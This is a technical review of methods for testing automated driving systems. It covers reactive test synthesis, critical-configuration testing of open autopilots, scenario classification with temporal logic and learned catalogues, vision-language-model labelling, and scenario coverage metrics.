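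### Steering a system through a test by blocking its routes

*Flow-Based Synthesis of Reactive Tests for Discrete Decision-Making Systems* (Graebener, Badithela and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for generating tests that respond to what the system does and that a correct system can always pass. The method models the system as states and transitions, but does not need to know how the system chooses between transitions. The system has an objective, such as reaching a goal. The tester adds a test objective hidden from the system, such as crossing difficult terrain on the way. The method then blocks as few transitions as possible while ensuring that at least one route to the goal remains and that every remaining route fulfils the test objective.

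Suppose a robot moves up, down, left or right on the grid below. It starts in cell 4 and has to reach cell 6, and the tester wants it to cross cell 5, which is slippery.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 (start) | 5 (slippery) | 6 (goal) |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The robot can avoid cell 5 by going through 1, 2 and 3 or through 7, 8 and 9. These detours share no transition, so the tester has to block at least one on each. Blocking the moves from 2 to 3 and from 8 to 9 is enough. The robot can still drive straight across cell 5, or enter it from cell 2 or cell 8, but every remaining route to the goal crosses cell 5.

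Blocking all three entrances to cell 6 would also ensure that no route avoids cell 5, but only because no route to cell 6 would remain. The condition that a correct system can still succeed rules out this solution.

The algorithm treats the grid as a network of pipes that can each carry one unit of water. With cell 5 removed, two units can flow from start to goal, and two is also the smallest number of pipes that must be cut to stop the flow. The algorithm solves a mixed-integer linear program (an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) to find cuts that stop all flow around the test objective but leave some flow through it.

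Some tests need reactive obstacles rather than fixed ones. Suppose a robot starts in a hall with a room on the left, a room on the right and a door to the goal, and the tester wants it to visit both rooms before reaching the goal. If the door is always open, the robot can leave at once, and if it is always shut, the robot can never reach the goal. A reactive obstacle keeps the door shut until the robot has visited both rooms, in either order. Planning this requires a separate copy of the hall in the network for each history: no room visited, only the left, only the right, or both. The program cuts the transition to the goal in the first three copies.

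Another vehicle can also do the blocking, but it can be in only one place at a time, so the method searches for a strategy that lets this vehicle produce the required blocks. If none exists, the method rules out that set of blocks and solves the optimisation problem again.

Graebener and colleagues proved that the optimal blocks force every successful run through the test objective. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so running time may grow very quickly with size, though their program reliably handled problems with thousands of whole-number variables. In experiments with a pair of four-legged robots, the course of a test changed with the robot's decisions, but the robot always met the intended challenge, such as running low on fuel. The experiments did not include cars. The method does not set exact speeds or positions, and the team suggests using falsification to choose them.

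### Critical configurations

Joseph Sifakis, one of the inventors of model checking, and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences start from the physics of a single conflict. They argue that most of the difficulty of driving lies in a few situations where a car must decide whether to wait or go (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2024). They tested merging at a yield sign, changing lanes, crossing at a yield sign and crossing at traffic lights.

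When merging, the tested car drives at speed v and is x metres from the merging point. Another car approaches on the main road, a metres from that point, at the speed limit L. A third car stands still f metres beyond it. B(v) is the distance the tested car needs to stop from speed v. If it accelerates, it reaches the merging point after time T at speed V. The conditions are:

- Waiting is safe if B(v) ≤ x.
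- Going is safe if L·T + B(L) ≤ a and B(V) ≤ f.

The first condition for going is that the approaching car has enough room to brake after the tested car merges. The second is that the tested car can stop behind the stationary car.

For example, Apollo, an open-source autopilot, needs 17.3 metres to stop from 10 m/s, so the test at that speed starts 17.3 metres before the merging point, the last place from which it can still stop and wait safely. Apollo would need about 1.6 seconds to reach the merging point. At the speed limit of 80 km/h, the approaching car covers about 36 metres in this time and needs another 59.5 to stop, so it must be at least 95.1 metres away. Apollo would reach the merging point at almost 12 m/s, so the stationary car must be at least 21.8 metres beyond it.

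The pair a = 95.1 and f = 21.8 is the critical configuration, with the least room for which this analysis guarantees that going is safe. A car that passes this test should also pass those with more room, because they are easier. If the stopping distances are right, every test is also fair, because the car can safely wait.

The critical values depend on the requirement used in the analysis. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), the tested car only has to reach the merging point first. This removes the term B(L) and reduces the critical distance in the example from 95 to about 36 metres, but the faster car behind is not guaranteed enough room to brake.

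### Verdicts on four open autopilots

In the 2024 study, Li and colleagues tested Apollo, Autoware and the autopilots built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. They varied the distances a and f from 0 to 320 metres in steps of 40, then used smaller steps wherever the autopilot switched between waiting and going. Of 14,506 tests, 3,962 (27%) revealed a defect, such as an accident, a software failure, a blocked road or a breach of traffic rules.

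| Situation | Apollo | Autoware | CARLA | LGSVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 0.8% | 18.0% | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Changing lanes | 33.3% | 0% | 17.5% | 10.5% |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 55.4% | 38.8% | 47.5% | 58.1% |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 27.9% | 16.7% | 0% | 100% |

The search concentrates on the most difficult distances, so these percentages are not failure rates on the road. Autoware never changed lanes, so its 0% does not indicate success. LGSVL failed every traffic-light test because it stopped inside the junction.

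Apollo had eight accidents while merging, all from a standing start with the approaching car 90 metres away. At 85 metres it waited, and at 95 metres it merged safely whenever the stationary car left it any room. At 90 metres, with a long clear road ahead, it set off just as the other car reached the merging point and hit its side. A search using only the initial 40-metre steps would have tried 80 and 120 metres and missed these accidents.

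To make the results repeatable, the team fixed random settings in two autopilots, switched off parallel processing in Apollo and changed the order in which Autoware runs its modules. The unmodified autopilots may therefore behave differently from the versions tested. For Apollo, Autoware and the CARLA autopilot, the test software passed on the true positions of other vehicles, so those tests could not reveal perception errors.

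### When a few tests can stand for many

Generalising from a few tests to many requires two assumptions about the autopilot. The first, which Li and colleagues call rationality, is that an autopilot that handles a difficult case also handles every easier version of it. The second, determinacy, is that an autopilot that completes a manoeuvre from one starting state would continue in the same way if a new test began at any point along the manoeuvre. Under both assumptions, engineers can test the critical configuration from the greatest distance at which a manoeuvre begins and skip easier cases and those that start later in the manoeuvre. If stopping distance and acceleration also vary steadily with speed, tests at a few speeds cover most cases in between. The further conclusion that a car that is safe in each type of situation is safe on a whole route assumes that other road users obey the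 rules.

Apollo broke the first assumption when it approached a merge at 15 m/s. It usually merged ahead of a car 70 metres away, but waited for cars between 90 and 150 metres away. This was safe but illogical, so success at 70 metres does not predict what happens at 100.

The 2025 study compared the four autopilots with four learned drivers, which are trained to turn sensor data directly into driving decisions. The first number in each table cell is the share of tests that failed around the switch from waiting to going. Any second number is the share that the driver failed despite passing a harder test.

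| Situation | InterFuser | MILE | Transfuser | LMDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging at a yield sign | 5.1%; 1.7% | 9.5% | 6.8%; 4.2% | 2.5%; 4.9% |
| Changing lanes | 12.5%; 3.8% | Never went | Never went | Never went |
| Crossing at a yield sign | 65.5% | 60.3% | 71.5% | Failed from every start |
| Crossing at traffic lights | 6.7% | 16.0%; 7.3% | Never went | Failed from every start |

All four learned drivers failed some tests that were easier than ones they had passed. Among the conventional autopilots, only Apollo did so, in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. Failures at the switch from waiting to going were common in both groups. (The 2025 table gives Autoware a failure rate of 61.2% for crossing at a yield sign, but according to the 2024 counts, that is the share of tests it handled safely.)

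Even irrelevant details changed LMDrive's decisions. It merged ahead of a car 35 metres away but waited for both cars when the team added a second one 45 metres away. The second car should not matter to a driver who merges ahead of the first.

None of the eight was determinate when accelerating, and only LGSVL was determinate when braking. In one test, CARLA's autopilot started at 5 m/s and crossed a junction safely. The team then started a new test from a state the autopilot had passed through in the first, when it was moving at 6.3 m/s. This time the autopilot accelerated less and collided with the approaching car.

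Some of this inconsistency comes from the definition of a state, which includes position and speed but not how hard the car is already braking. When Apollo brakes from 20 m/s, it stops in 50 metres, the last 20.4 of which it travels after slowing to 15 m/s. If a test starts at 15 m/s, Apollo needs 31.7 metres to stop, because its braking has to build up from zero. Adding the current braking force to the state might remove this difference, but would add another quantity to vary in the tests.

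Failures remain informative without either assumption, because they show what the autopilot did in a situation it could have handled by waiting. Passes lose most of their value, because a learned driver's pass at the critical configuration is evidence only about that configuration. Engineers have to test the easier cases as well. Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start, but they find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee rationality in a driver that is learned as a whole.

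### Scenario languages

With a scenario language, an engineer describes a situation and the computer fills in the details. Scenic, a widely used example, is a probabilistic programming language in which the engineer states how objects relate in space and time and assigns probability distributions to uncertain values. The program then draws concrete scenarios from these distributions. Goyal and colleagues point out that someone still has to write each scenario by hand, whereas VIVAS derives its scenarios from a coverage criterion.

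Scenic programs can also contain requirements, and the sampler discards any draw that breaks one. Suppose a car cuts in 10 to 60 metres ahead of the tested car and drives 0 to 30 km/h slower, with all values equally likely. The engineer requires that at least four seconds remain before a collision if neither car brakes. This excludes a gap of 20 metres at a difference of 30 km/h, which leaves 2.4 seconds. About 84% of draws meet the requirement. A stricter requirement would lower this share and slow sampling, and it might remove difficult situations that a good driver could handle.

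In 2020, Fremont, Kim and colleagues used Scenic to compare simulation with reality in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They chose tests from simulations of Apollo and repeated them on a track with a real car. Of the tests that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and 93.3% of the safe ones were also safe there. Simulation was therefore useful for selecting track tests, but more than a third of the failures it predicted did not occur on the track. The result applies to one car, one simulator and an old version of Apollo.

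*ScenicNL*, by Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), describes a system that uses several language models, Scenic's compiler and a simulator to turn reports of California crashes involving automated cars into Scenic programs. The compiler can reject a program that breaks the rules of the language, but not one that merely puts a car in the wrong lane. A temporal-logic monitor could catch that mistake if someone first wrote down what the crash report requires.

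A scenario can also run correctly and match its description, yet leave the tested car no way to avoid a crash. Li and colleagues collected figures on how often the accidents produced by automatic test methods were due to this or some other fault of the surrounding traffic. These methods include AV-Fuzzer and DriveFuzz, which repeatedly alter scenarios to provoke failures.

| Test method | Accidents | Not attributable to the tested car |
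|---|---|---|
| Other cars start at random places and keep a constant speed | 1,109 | 100% |
| AV-Fuzzer | 192 | 79% |
| DriveFuzz | 31 | 32% |
| CARLA's public ranking | 104 | 24% |
| Other cars controlled by reinforcement learning | 256 to 290 | 5.9% to 36.7% |

The figure for CARLA's ranking comes from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), which found that the ranking does not distinguish avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones, so a driver can lose points for a crash that nobody could have prevented.

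Counting accidents can mislead even when the tests are fair. DoppelTest, a tool that has the tested autopilot drive every car and starts all the cars from rest, produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but only four were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes to objects that did not affect the tested car's decision.

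## How are recorded drives sorted into scenario classes?

A thousand hours of ordinary driving may repeat the same few situations, as DoppelTest's accidents did. Engineers therefore sort recordings into scenario classes. A class contains all concrete scenarios that share the same combination of chosen features, such as "left turn, pedestrian crossing, no oncoming traffic".

*Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to sort recorded drives into scenario classes using temporal logic. The method needs a map and a record of every road user's position and speed. A program cuts the recording into segments, starting a new one when the tested car enters another road. It then checks which features hold in each segment.

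Suppose a recorded segment shows a car waiting to turn left while an oncoming car and a pedestrian cross its path. If only three features can vary (turning left or going straight, oncoming traffic or none, a crossing pedestrian or none), there are 2³ = 8 classes. The segment belongs to one of these classes, so it covers 12.5% of them.

### Features as formulas

Ordinary temporal logic is enough to define many features. In the code published with *Validating Behavioral Requirements, Conditions, and Rules of Autonomous Systems with Scenario-Based Testing* (Schallau and Naujokat, 2022), "pedestrian crossed" is true if, at some moment, a pedestrian is in the car's lane and at most 10 metres ahead. For other features, the team added two operators to an existing logic and named the result Counting Metric First-Order Temporal Binding Logic (CMFTBL).

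The minimum prevalence operator, written ▽ᵖ, means "for at least a fraction p of the time". The team uses it to decide whether a vehicle v is driving through a junction:

isInJunction(v) = ▽⁰·⁸ (the road under v is a junction)

In a segment of 20 scenes, the formula holds if the road is a junction in 17 of them (85%) but not if it is a junction in only 15 (75%). "Always" would be too strict here because a single scene on the approach road would make it false, and "eventually" would be too lenient because a single scene in the junction would make it true. The operator counts scenes, not seconds, so the result can change if the number of scenes per second varies within the recording.

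The binding operator, written ↓, saves a value so that the formula can compare it with later ones. The team uses it to detect a lane change:

changedLane(v) = ↓ l := lane of v (eventually, lane of v ≠ l)

If the car starts in lane 2, l keeps the value 2 for the rest of the segment, and the formula is true as soon as the car is in any other lane. Without the saved value, the formula could only compare the current lane with itself. Binding only makes formulas shorter, because the older logic could already express this comparison. Minimum prevalence lets engineers state properties that the older logic could not.

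### Arranging features in a tree

Many features depend on others. A car cannot change lanes on a single-lane road, for example. Schallau and colleagues therefore arrange features in a tree in which each node sets a minimum and a maximum for how many of its children may hold. Their smallest tree describes the road and what the car does on it:

- **Road type** (exactly one of the following)
  - **Junction:** the car follows its lane, turns right or turns left (exactly one)
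  - **Single-lane road:** stop sign, yield sign or red light (at most one)
  - **Multi-lane road:** the car changes lanes or stays in its lane (exactly one), and there may be a red light

The program starts at the top of the tree and checks the formulas of each node's children. It continues only below features whose formulas hold, so it never looks for lane changes in a junction segment. The features it finds form the segment's class.

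### Counting the classes

The limits also determine how many classes a tree has. A feature without children counts as 1. For any other node q, the number of classes is

|q| = Σ Π |q′|

The sum is over all sets of children that the limits allow, and the product is over the children q′ in each set. The formula therefore adds alternatives and multiplies features that occur together.

In the small tree, a junction has three classes, one for each manoeuvre. A single-lane road has four, because there may be one of three signs or signals, or none. A multi-lane road also has four, because each of its two manoeuvres can occur with or without a red light. This gives 3 + 4 + 4 = 11 classes. If the nine features at the ends of the branches could vary independently, there would be 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

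The full tree adds other road users to each road type. For example, a multi-lane road may have any combination of oncoming traffic, a crossing pedestrian, a vehicle that the car follows, and overtaking.

| Road type | Manoeuvres | Signs and signals | Combinations of other road users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 3 | – | 2³ = 8 | 24 |
| Single-lane road | – | 4 | 2³ = 8 | 32 |
| Multi-lane road | 2 | 2 | 2⁴ = 16 | 64 |

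The tree also distinguishes seven kinds of weather, three levels of traffic density and two times of day, which gives (24 + 32 + 64) × 7 × 3 × 2 = 5,040 classes.

One more yes-or-no feature that can occur in any class, such as a cyclist nearby, would double the number of classes to 10,080. Ten such features would raise it to about 5.2 million, and the 113,767 segments from the team's experiment could then cover at most 2.2% of the classes.

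### A thousand hours of simulated traffic

The team ran the CARLA simulator 100 times for five minutes each, with up to 200 vehicles and 30 pedestrians. CARLA's autopilot drove every vehicle. The program analysed each run from every vehicle's viewpoint, which turned about eight hours of simulated traffic into 1,104 hours of driving data. Sorting all the segments took 118 minutes on one processor core. The team used the full tree and five smaller ones that contain only some of its features.

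| Features in the tree | Possible classes | Classes seen | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, signs and manoeuvres (the small tree) | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| Weather, traffic density and time of day | 42 | 41 | 97.6% |
| A selection centred on pedestrians | 84 | 76 | 90.5% |
| Other road users and traffic density | 96 | 70 | 72.9% |
| The small tree, other road users and traffic density | 360 | 175 | 48.6% |
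| All features | 5,040 | 1,338 | 26.5% |

The same drives therefore give a coverage of 100% or 26.5%, depending on the features the engineers chose.

The data are also less varied than you would expect from 1,104 hours. All the vehicles in a run share the same map, weather and time of day, which CARLA set at random for each run, so the 100 runs cover at most 100 combinations of these conditions.

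Most segments fell into a few classes. In the 360-class tree, 15 classes held 85,120 segments, or 75% of the total, and the other 160 classes that occurred held the remaining 28,647. More driving of the same kind would mostly add segments to the common classes. All the classes in the small tree had appeared after 12,233 segments. In the weather tree, 41 classes had appeared after about 59,000 segments, and the last class did not appear in the remaining 54,000 or so.

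### Finding the reasons for gaps

The full tree had 3,702 classes that never occurred, too many for anyone to examine one by one. The team therefore looked for pairs of features that never occurred together and found only five:

- overtaking and a lane change
- overtaking and a red light
- a stop sign and high traffic density
- a yield sign and high traffic density
- a yield sign and medium traffic density

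These five pairs account for 1,344 of the missing classes. The two pairs with overtaking rule out 24 of the 64 combinations on multi-lane roads. Each combination has 42 variations of weather, traffic density and time of day, so these two pairs account for 1,008 classes. Each of the three pairs with signs rules out another 112. In the other 2,358 missing classes, every pair of features occurred somewhere in the data, but the full combination did not.

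The gaps involving yield signs exist because the three maps in the experiment had only one junction with such a sign, on a small side road where traffic was seldom heavy. More runs on the same maps would probably not fill them, but a map with a yield sign on a busy road would.

Overtaking occurred in only 49 of 19,913 segments on multi-lane roads, and all 49 also had oncoming traffic. This could be chance, so it does not show that overtaking without oncoming traffic was impossible in the simulation. Oncoming traffic was present in 95.4% of all multi-lane segments, so if the two features were unrelated, there would be a 10% chance (0.954⁴⁹) that all 49 had it. No segment included both overtaking and a lane change, which is harder to explain because drivers usually change lanes to overtake. The cause may be the autopilot's driving style or the way the team defined overtaking.

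Once engineers know which combinations are missing, they can try to generate them. TU Dortmund University's project page, *Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Robotic Systems*, lists a student thesis on doing this with the scenario language Scenic.

### Impossible classes and invalid ones

The class count depends only on the limits in the tree. The program does not check whether the formulas can be true together, and Schallau and Naujokat have not shown whether an algorithm could always decide this for their logic. Even a logically possible combination might never occur in real traffic. Some missing classes may therefore be impossible, which would make coverage look lower than it should.

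A later tree from the same group contains classes that can never occur. In *Post-hoc Scenario-based Testing of Automated Driving Systems*, Schallau, Schmid and colleagues (2025) used it to classify the driving of three model cars. The tree allows a segment to have one, two or all three of the features "no steering", "low steering" and "hard steering", which gives seven combinations. But the formula for low steering requires that no hard steering occurs, so the two combinations that include both are impossible. Under its limits on how many features a segment can combine, the tree has 3,024 classes, of which at least 864 are impossible.

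Conversely, a recording can show a combination that the tree forbids. For example, having both a stop sign and a yield sign apply to the same single-lane segment breaks the "at most one" limit. Schallau and colleagues call this an invalid class and treat it as a sign of a mistake in the tree, the formulas or the map data.

Gaps between formulas can cause invalid classes too. In the model-car tree, exactly one of three speed features has to hold: above 2.75 m/s, between 2 and 2.75 m/s, or below 2 m/s. Each formula requires the car to be in its range for at least half of the segment. A car that spends 40% of a segment in the top range and 30% in each of the other two satisfies none of them, so its segment has no valid class. The recording is correct, so the engineers would have to change the formulas.

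### Adding a verdict to each class

A scenario class describes what happened but not whether the car drove well. In the 2025 study, the team added monitors that check requirements and report the class in which each violation occurred. They used STARS, the group's open-source classification tool.

The three model cars, each 40 centimetres long, drove 30 laps of an oval track in a platoon, sending one another their position and speed by radio. The team cut the roughly eight minutes of data into segments by acceleration and braking, which gave 673 segments for the second car and 622 for the third. The team did not need to design any test scenarios in advance.

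One monitor reported 64 cases of braking harder than 3 m/s². Most occurred in the tight curve or just before it, which led the team to discover that the cars entered the curve too fast and had to brake hard to stay on the track. In three cases, hard braking left the third car too far behind the second. Another monitor found 126 cases in which a car changed speed without sending the required message. The software should have compared the size of the change with a limit, but it kept the minus sign when a car slowed down. A negative number never reached the limit, so the cars announced only increases in speed. The team had not known about this bug.

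The scenario class was essential for explaining the braking, but a monitor alone would have found the message bug. The team did not report how many classes the drives covered.

### What changes with real sensors

Both experiments used nearly perfect information. CARLA supplied the exact position of every road user, and a motion capture system tracked the model cars. Schallau and colleagues had no labelled data for testing their CARLA formulas, so they checked them by watching videos of the simulation. They expect that real recordings will need more complex formulas, and hope that minimum prevalence can compensate for some sensor errors.

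*Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on 850 real drives of 15 seconds each. A program turns each camera image into a scene graph, a network that records the objects in view and how they relate, such as "car 3 is in the right lane". A model checker then searches the sequence of graphs for scenarios written in temporal logic. For a cut-in from the right, the formula requires another car to drive in the lane to the right, then enter the tested car's lane at an angle ahead, and then end up directly in front at close range.

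The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of reported cases that are correct) with recall (the share of actual cases found). A score of 1 is perfect. A reported case counted as correct only if it identified the right vehicle and covered at least half of the scenario's duration.

| Scenario | Cases | Camera only | With positions and speeds | With a detailed map as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
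| Cut-in from the right | 64 | 0.327 | 0.813 | 0.855 |
| Following within 30 metres | 1,370 | 0.238 | 0.423 | 0.607 |
| Following within 60 metres | 1,948 | 0.259 | 0.389 | 0.552 |

With all the data, the program found 50 of the 64 cut-ins. Many of the errors came from the tracking software, which split 34% of the vehicles into two or more tracks, as if one car had vanished and another had appeared. A formula that follows one car through three stages then fails, even though each stage is visible in the recording. Minimum prevalence would not solve this problem, because it tolerates wrong values in some scenes but still requires each car to keep the same identity. When Ramdhan and colleagues ignored vehicle identity, the score for following within 60 metres rose from 0.552 to 0.827.

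Even the better scores may overstate performance on new recordings. The added positions and speeds came from the dataset's annotations, and the team used the same annotations and maps to create the list of correct answers, only some of which it checked by hand. The scores therefore measure agreement between two methods that share much of their data.

Sorting the drives also revealed gaps in the dataset. The program found 55 cut-ins from the right, seven of them on wet roads, but none in rain or snow.

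### Classes learned from data

Engineers can let a program group similar recordings instead of writing formulas. NASA clustered its simulation results this way, and researchers now use neural networks to cluster traffic. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained such a network on drone recordings of German motorways. The network compresses each three-second scenario into 64 numbers and replaces them with the closest entry in a fixed-size catalogue. A second part of the network reconstructs the original movements from that entry, and training adjusts both the network and the catalogue to improve the reconstruction. Each catalogue entry becomes a scenario class.

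The engineer chooses the number of classes. Roßberg and colleagues tried catalogues with 64, 128 and 256 entries. Larger catalogues reproduced the movements more accurately but did not improve predictions of what a vehicle would do next. With all three, the network correctly predicted whether a vehicle would keep its lane, move left or move right in 85% to 90% of cases. The team knows of no reliable way to determine the best number of classes, so coverage of a learned catalogue depends as much on human choices as coverage of a tree does. The learned classes also lack descriptions of what they mean.

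In a follow-up, *Behavior-Centric Extraction of Scenarios from Highway Traffic Data*, Roßberg, Hasirlioglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned classes depend on what matters to the driver. They sorted 16,768 lane-change scenarios into 64 classes, then modified some scenarios by adding a distant vehicle that kept a constant speed and had no effect on the car changing lanes. The class should have stayed the same, but did so in only 6.8% of cases.

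The team then trained the network to predict two more things from the catalogue entry, the type of manoeuvre and how strongly each nearby vehicle affected the car. With this training, the share of cases in which an irrelevant vehicle left the class unchanged rose to 56.8%. The test was small, and the reported percentages fit 3 of 44 cases before the change and 25 of 44 after it.

An extra vehicle can change the class a tree assigns only if one of the tree's formulas refers to that vehicle. A distant car could still change the class by raising traffic density from low to medium, but an engineer could see which formula caused the change and correct it.

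Simple rules also did better at finding where a scenario begins. The 2026 study compared methods for detecting changes in a driver's behaviour, such as the start of braking or of a lane change. Rules based on acceleration and sideways movement found 109 of the 119 changes that people had marked, with 38 false alarms. A method based on learned classes found 86, with 199 false alarms. The study attributes this partly to the motorway data, in which most vehicles drive steadily and provide few examples of change.

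### Labels from vision-language models

Maps and vehicle positions seldom capture everything that matters about a scene. For instance, a list of positions does not show whether a school bus has its stop sign extended. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can supply such details. Ramdhan and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to label the weather and road surface, with F1 scores of 0.94 and 0.98 against human labels. They store each answer in the scene graph, so later searches of the same data always give the same result.

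The model was less reliable with school buses. The team added seven dashcam videos that showed a bus with its stop sign extended, and the program found all seven. It also wrongly reported an extended sign in seven of the other 850 recordings, so half of its reports were false. The study's main measure for this task, the average of the success rates on recordings with and without the scenario, was still 0.996. The false reports barely lower this average because recordings without an extended sign far outnumber those with one.

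*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) uses recall to compare how well several vision-language models identify road markings, signs, weather and other conditions. Recall alone has a similar weakness, because a model that named every possible condition for every image would score 100%.

Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues (2025), at Stanford University and the robotics company Nuro, used these models on a much larger scale in *SCOUT*. They labelled 90,000 real scenes of 5 to 15 seconds using 68 types of traffic conflict, such as a car turning across another's path. They fine-tuned the vision-language model Gemma 3 on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label 80,000 more. They then trained a much smaller model, also called SCOUT, to reproduce those labels from data the car's perception software had already computed.

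| Method | Average F1 score | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | – | 10 to 15 minutes |
| Fine-tuned Gemma 3 | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds |
| SCOUT | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds |

At these speeds, Gemma 3 would need about 72 days to label all 90,000 scenes on one graphics card, and SCOUT less than eight.

Gemma 3 got all 68 labels right in 76.2% of the scenes, and its agreement on individual labels was 84.5%. The second figure probably covers only some of the labels, because if it covered all of them, each scene with a mistake would have an implausible average of about 44 wrong labels. The "human" labels used as correct answers also came mostly from an automated program designed by experts, so the scores measure how well the models imitate that program, including any mistakes it makes.

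## How is scenario coverage measured, and what do approval rules require?

Once engineers have sorted their drives into classes, they can count how many classes their tests reach. They can also count intervals of a speed range, patterns of cars on the road or seconds of recorded driving. The same drives can have a different coverage percentage depending on what engineers count.

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews such measures and cites Alexander and colleagues, who proposed in 2015 that a useful measure should be a percentage and that 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven does not qualify because it has no upper limit. Neither does the number of failures found, because nobody knows the total number of failures.

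| Measure | What engineers count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Feature combinations | Combinations of t feature values that occur in at least one test | All possible combinations of t feature values |
| Parameter ranges | Intervals of a range that contain at least one test | All intervals |
| Graph patterns | Road users who belong to a known traffic pattern | All road users in the scenes |
| Simulated behaviour | Different situations that the simulation produced | All situations it could produce |
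| Generated traffic | Requested conditions that appear in a valid run | All requested conditions |
| Tags in a scenario database | Pairs of a scenario category and a tag that occur together | All such pairs |
| Time in a scenario database | Recorded moments that belong to a scenario | All recorded moments |

### Combinations and ranges

Coverage of feature combinations depends heavily on t, the number of features in each combination. Suppose a scenario has ten yes-or-no features, such as rain, darkness and a nearby cyclist, and an engineer runs only two tests, one with all ten features present and one with none.

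| t | Possible combinations | Combinations in the two tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 180 | 90 | 50% |
| 3 | 960 | 240 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 2 | 0.2% |

Scenario-class coverage corresponds to the bottom row, without the combinations that the feature tree rules out.

For quantities such as gaps and speeds, engineers can divide each range into intervals and count how many the tests reach. Weissensteiner and colleagues (2023), reviewed by de Gelder and colleagues, consider each parameter separately. Suppose the gap to a car cutting in ranges from 10 to 60 metres, the car is 0 to 30 km/h slower, and each range has ten intervals. Ten tests in which the gap and the speed difference increase together reach every interval of both parameters, so coverage is 100%. But they reach only 10 of the 100 combinations, and because every test with a short gap has a small speed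 difference, they miss the most dangerous case, a much slower car at a short distance.

Glasmacher and colleagues (2023) treat the parameters together. They represent each recorded scenario as an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, in a space with one dimension for each parameter. Coverage after N scenarios is V(N)/V∞, where V(N) is the volume that all the ellipsoids fill together and V∞ is an estimate of the volume they would fill with unlimited data. To estimate V∞, the team assumes that the volume grows along a Weibull curve:

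V(N)/V∞ = 1 − exp(−(N/λ)^β)

The constants λ and β come from the data. With λ = 1,000 and β = 1, coverage is 63% after 1,000 scenarios and 95% after 3,000, but it never reaches 100%. The limit, V∞, is extrapolated from the drives already recorded. If all of them took place in summer, V∞ does not reflect how cars brake on ice.

### Patterns of road users

A list of parameters becomes unwieldy when the number of road users changes from scene to scene. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) therefore represents each scene as a graph. Each road user is a node that stores its lane, position and speed. Edges connect road users who follow each other, drive in neighbouring lanes in the same direction, or drive in opposite directions.

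A program first lists all such relations within set distances, for example 100 metres for cars in the same lane and 50 metres for cars in neighbouring lanes. It then adds them to the graph, starting with cars that follow each other, and leaves out any relation that the graph already implies. If three cars drive in a row, it connects each car to the next but not the first to the last.

Engineers also draw small graphs of typical situations, which Mühlenstädt and Bause call archetypes. An archetype might consist of two cars in one lane and a third in the lane beside them. The program searches each scene for these archetypes and calculates

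node coverage = road users who belong to at least one matching archetype / all road users.

When three of the five road users in a scene match an archetype, coverage is 60%. If the other two are an oncoming lorry and a pedestrian, the engineers know which archetypes to add next. A low score can therefore mean that the list of archetypes is too short, even if the recordings are varied.

Mühlenstädt and Bause applied the method to real recordings from the Argoverse 2 dataset and to simulated traffic from CARLA. They also trained a neural network to turn each graph into a list of numbers, so that engineers can find unusual scenes and groups of similar ones without drawing archetypes. A graph can represent any number of road users, but a car 8 metres behind another and one 80 metres behind both count as following. To distinguish them, engineers have to include the distance in the pattern.

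### Behaviour of simulated pedestrians

Franco-Vivo (2025) measured coverage in a simulation where pedestrians make their own decisions, in *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. A car drives along a straight two-lane road 99 metres long, with one to five pedestrians on the pavements. Franco-Vivo compared six ways of controlling the pedestrians. The simplest pedestrians act at random, others cross when the car comes close, and the most elaborate predict what will happen and plan their route. Franco-Vivo ran each combination of method and number of pedestrians five times, with 100 tests in each run.

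A test counted as "interesting" if a pedestrian stepped into the car's path while the car could still avoid a collision. The simulation then ended the test and started another. Situation coverage measured how many different situations the tests had produced.

When there were few pedestrians, those that made better decisions produced more interesting tests but lower situation coverage. Their tests ended sooner, so they had less time to produce new situations. Choosing pedestrians by coverage alone would therefore have favored those that challenged the car less often.

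### Traffic from learned world models

A world model is a program, often a neural network, that generates what happens next on the road in response to the tested car's actions. Testers can request a situation in words, but the model may not generate it. A request for a pedestrian crossing the street on a rainy night might produce a daytime scene with no pedestrians.

Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore separate what testers request, what appears in the simulation and what counts as valid evidence. If R is the set of requested conditions and E is the set of conditions that appear in at least one valid run, then

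valid coverage = |E ∩ R| / |R|.

A run is not valid evidence if it contains something implausible, such as a crash caused by an error in the generated scene, or if it repeats an earlier failure. Suppose a tester requests ten conditions and eight appear, two of them only in invalid runs. Coverage is 100% if it counts the conditions requested, 80% if it counts those that appeared, and 60% if it counts only those that appeared in valid runs.

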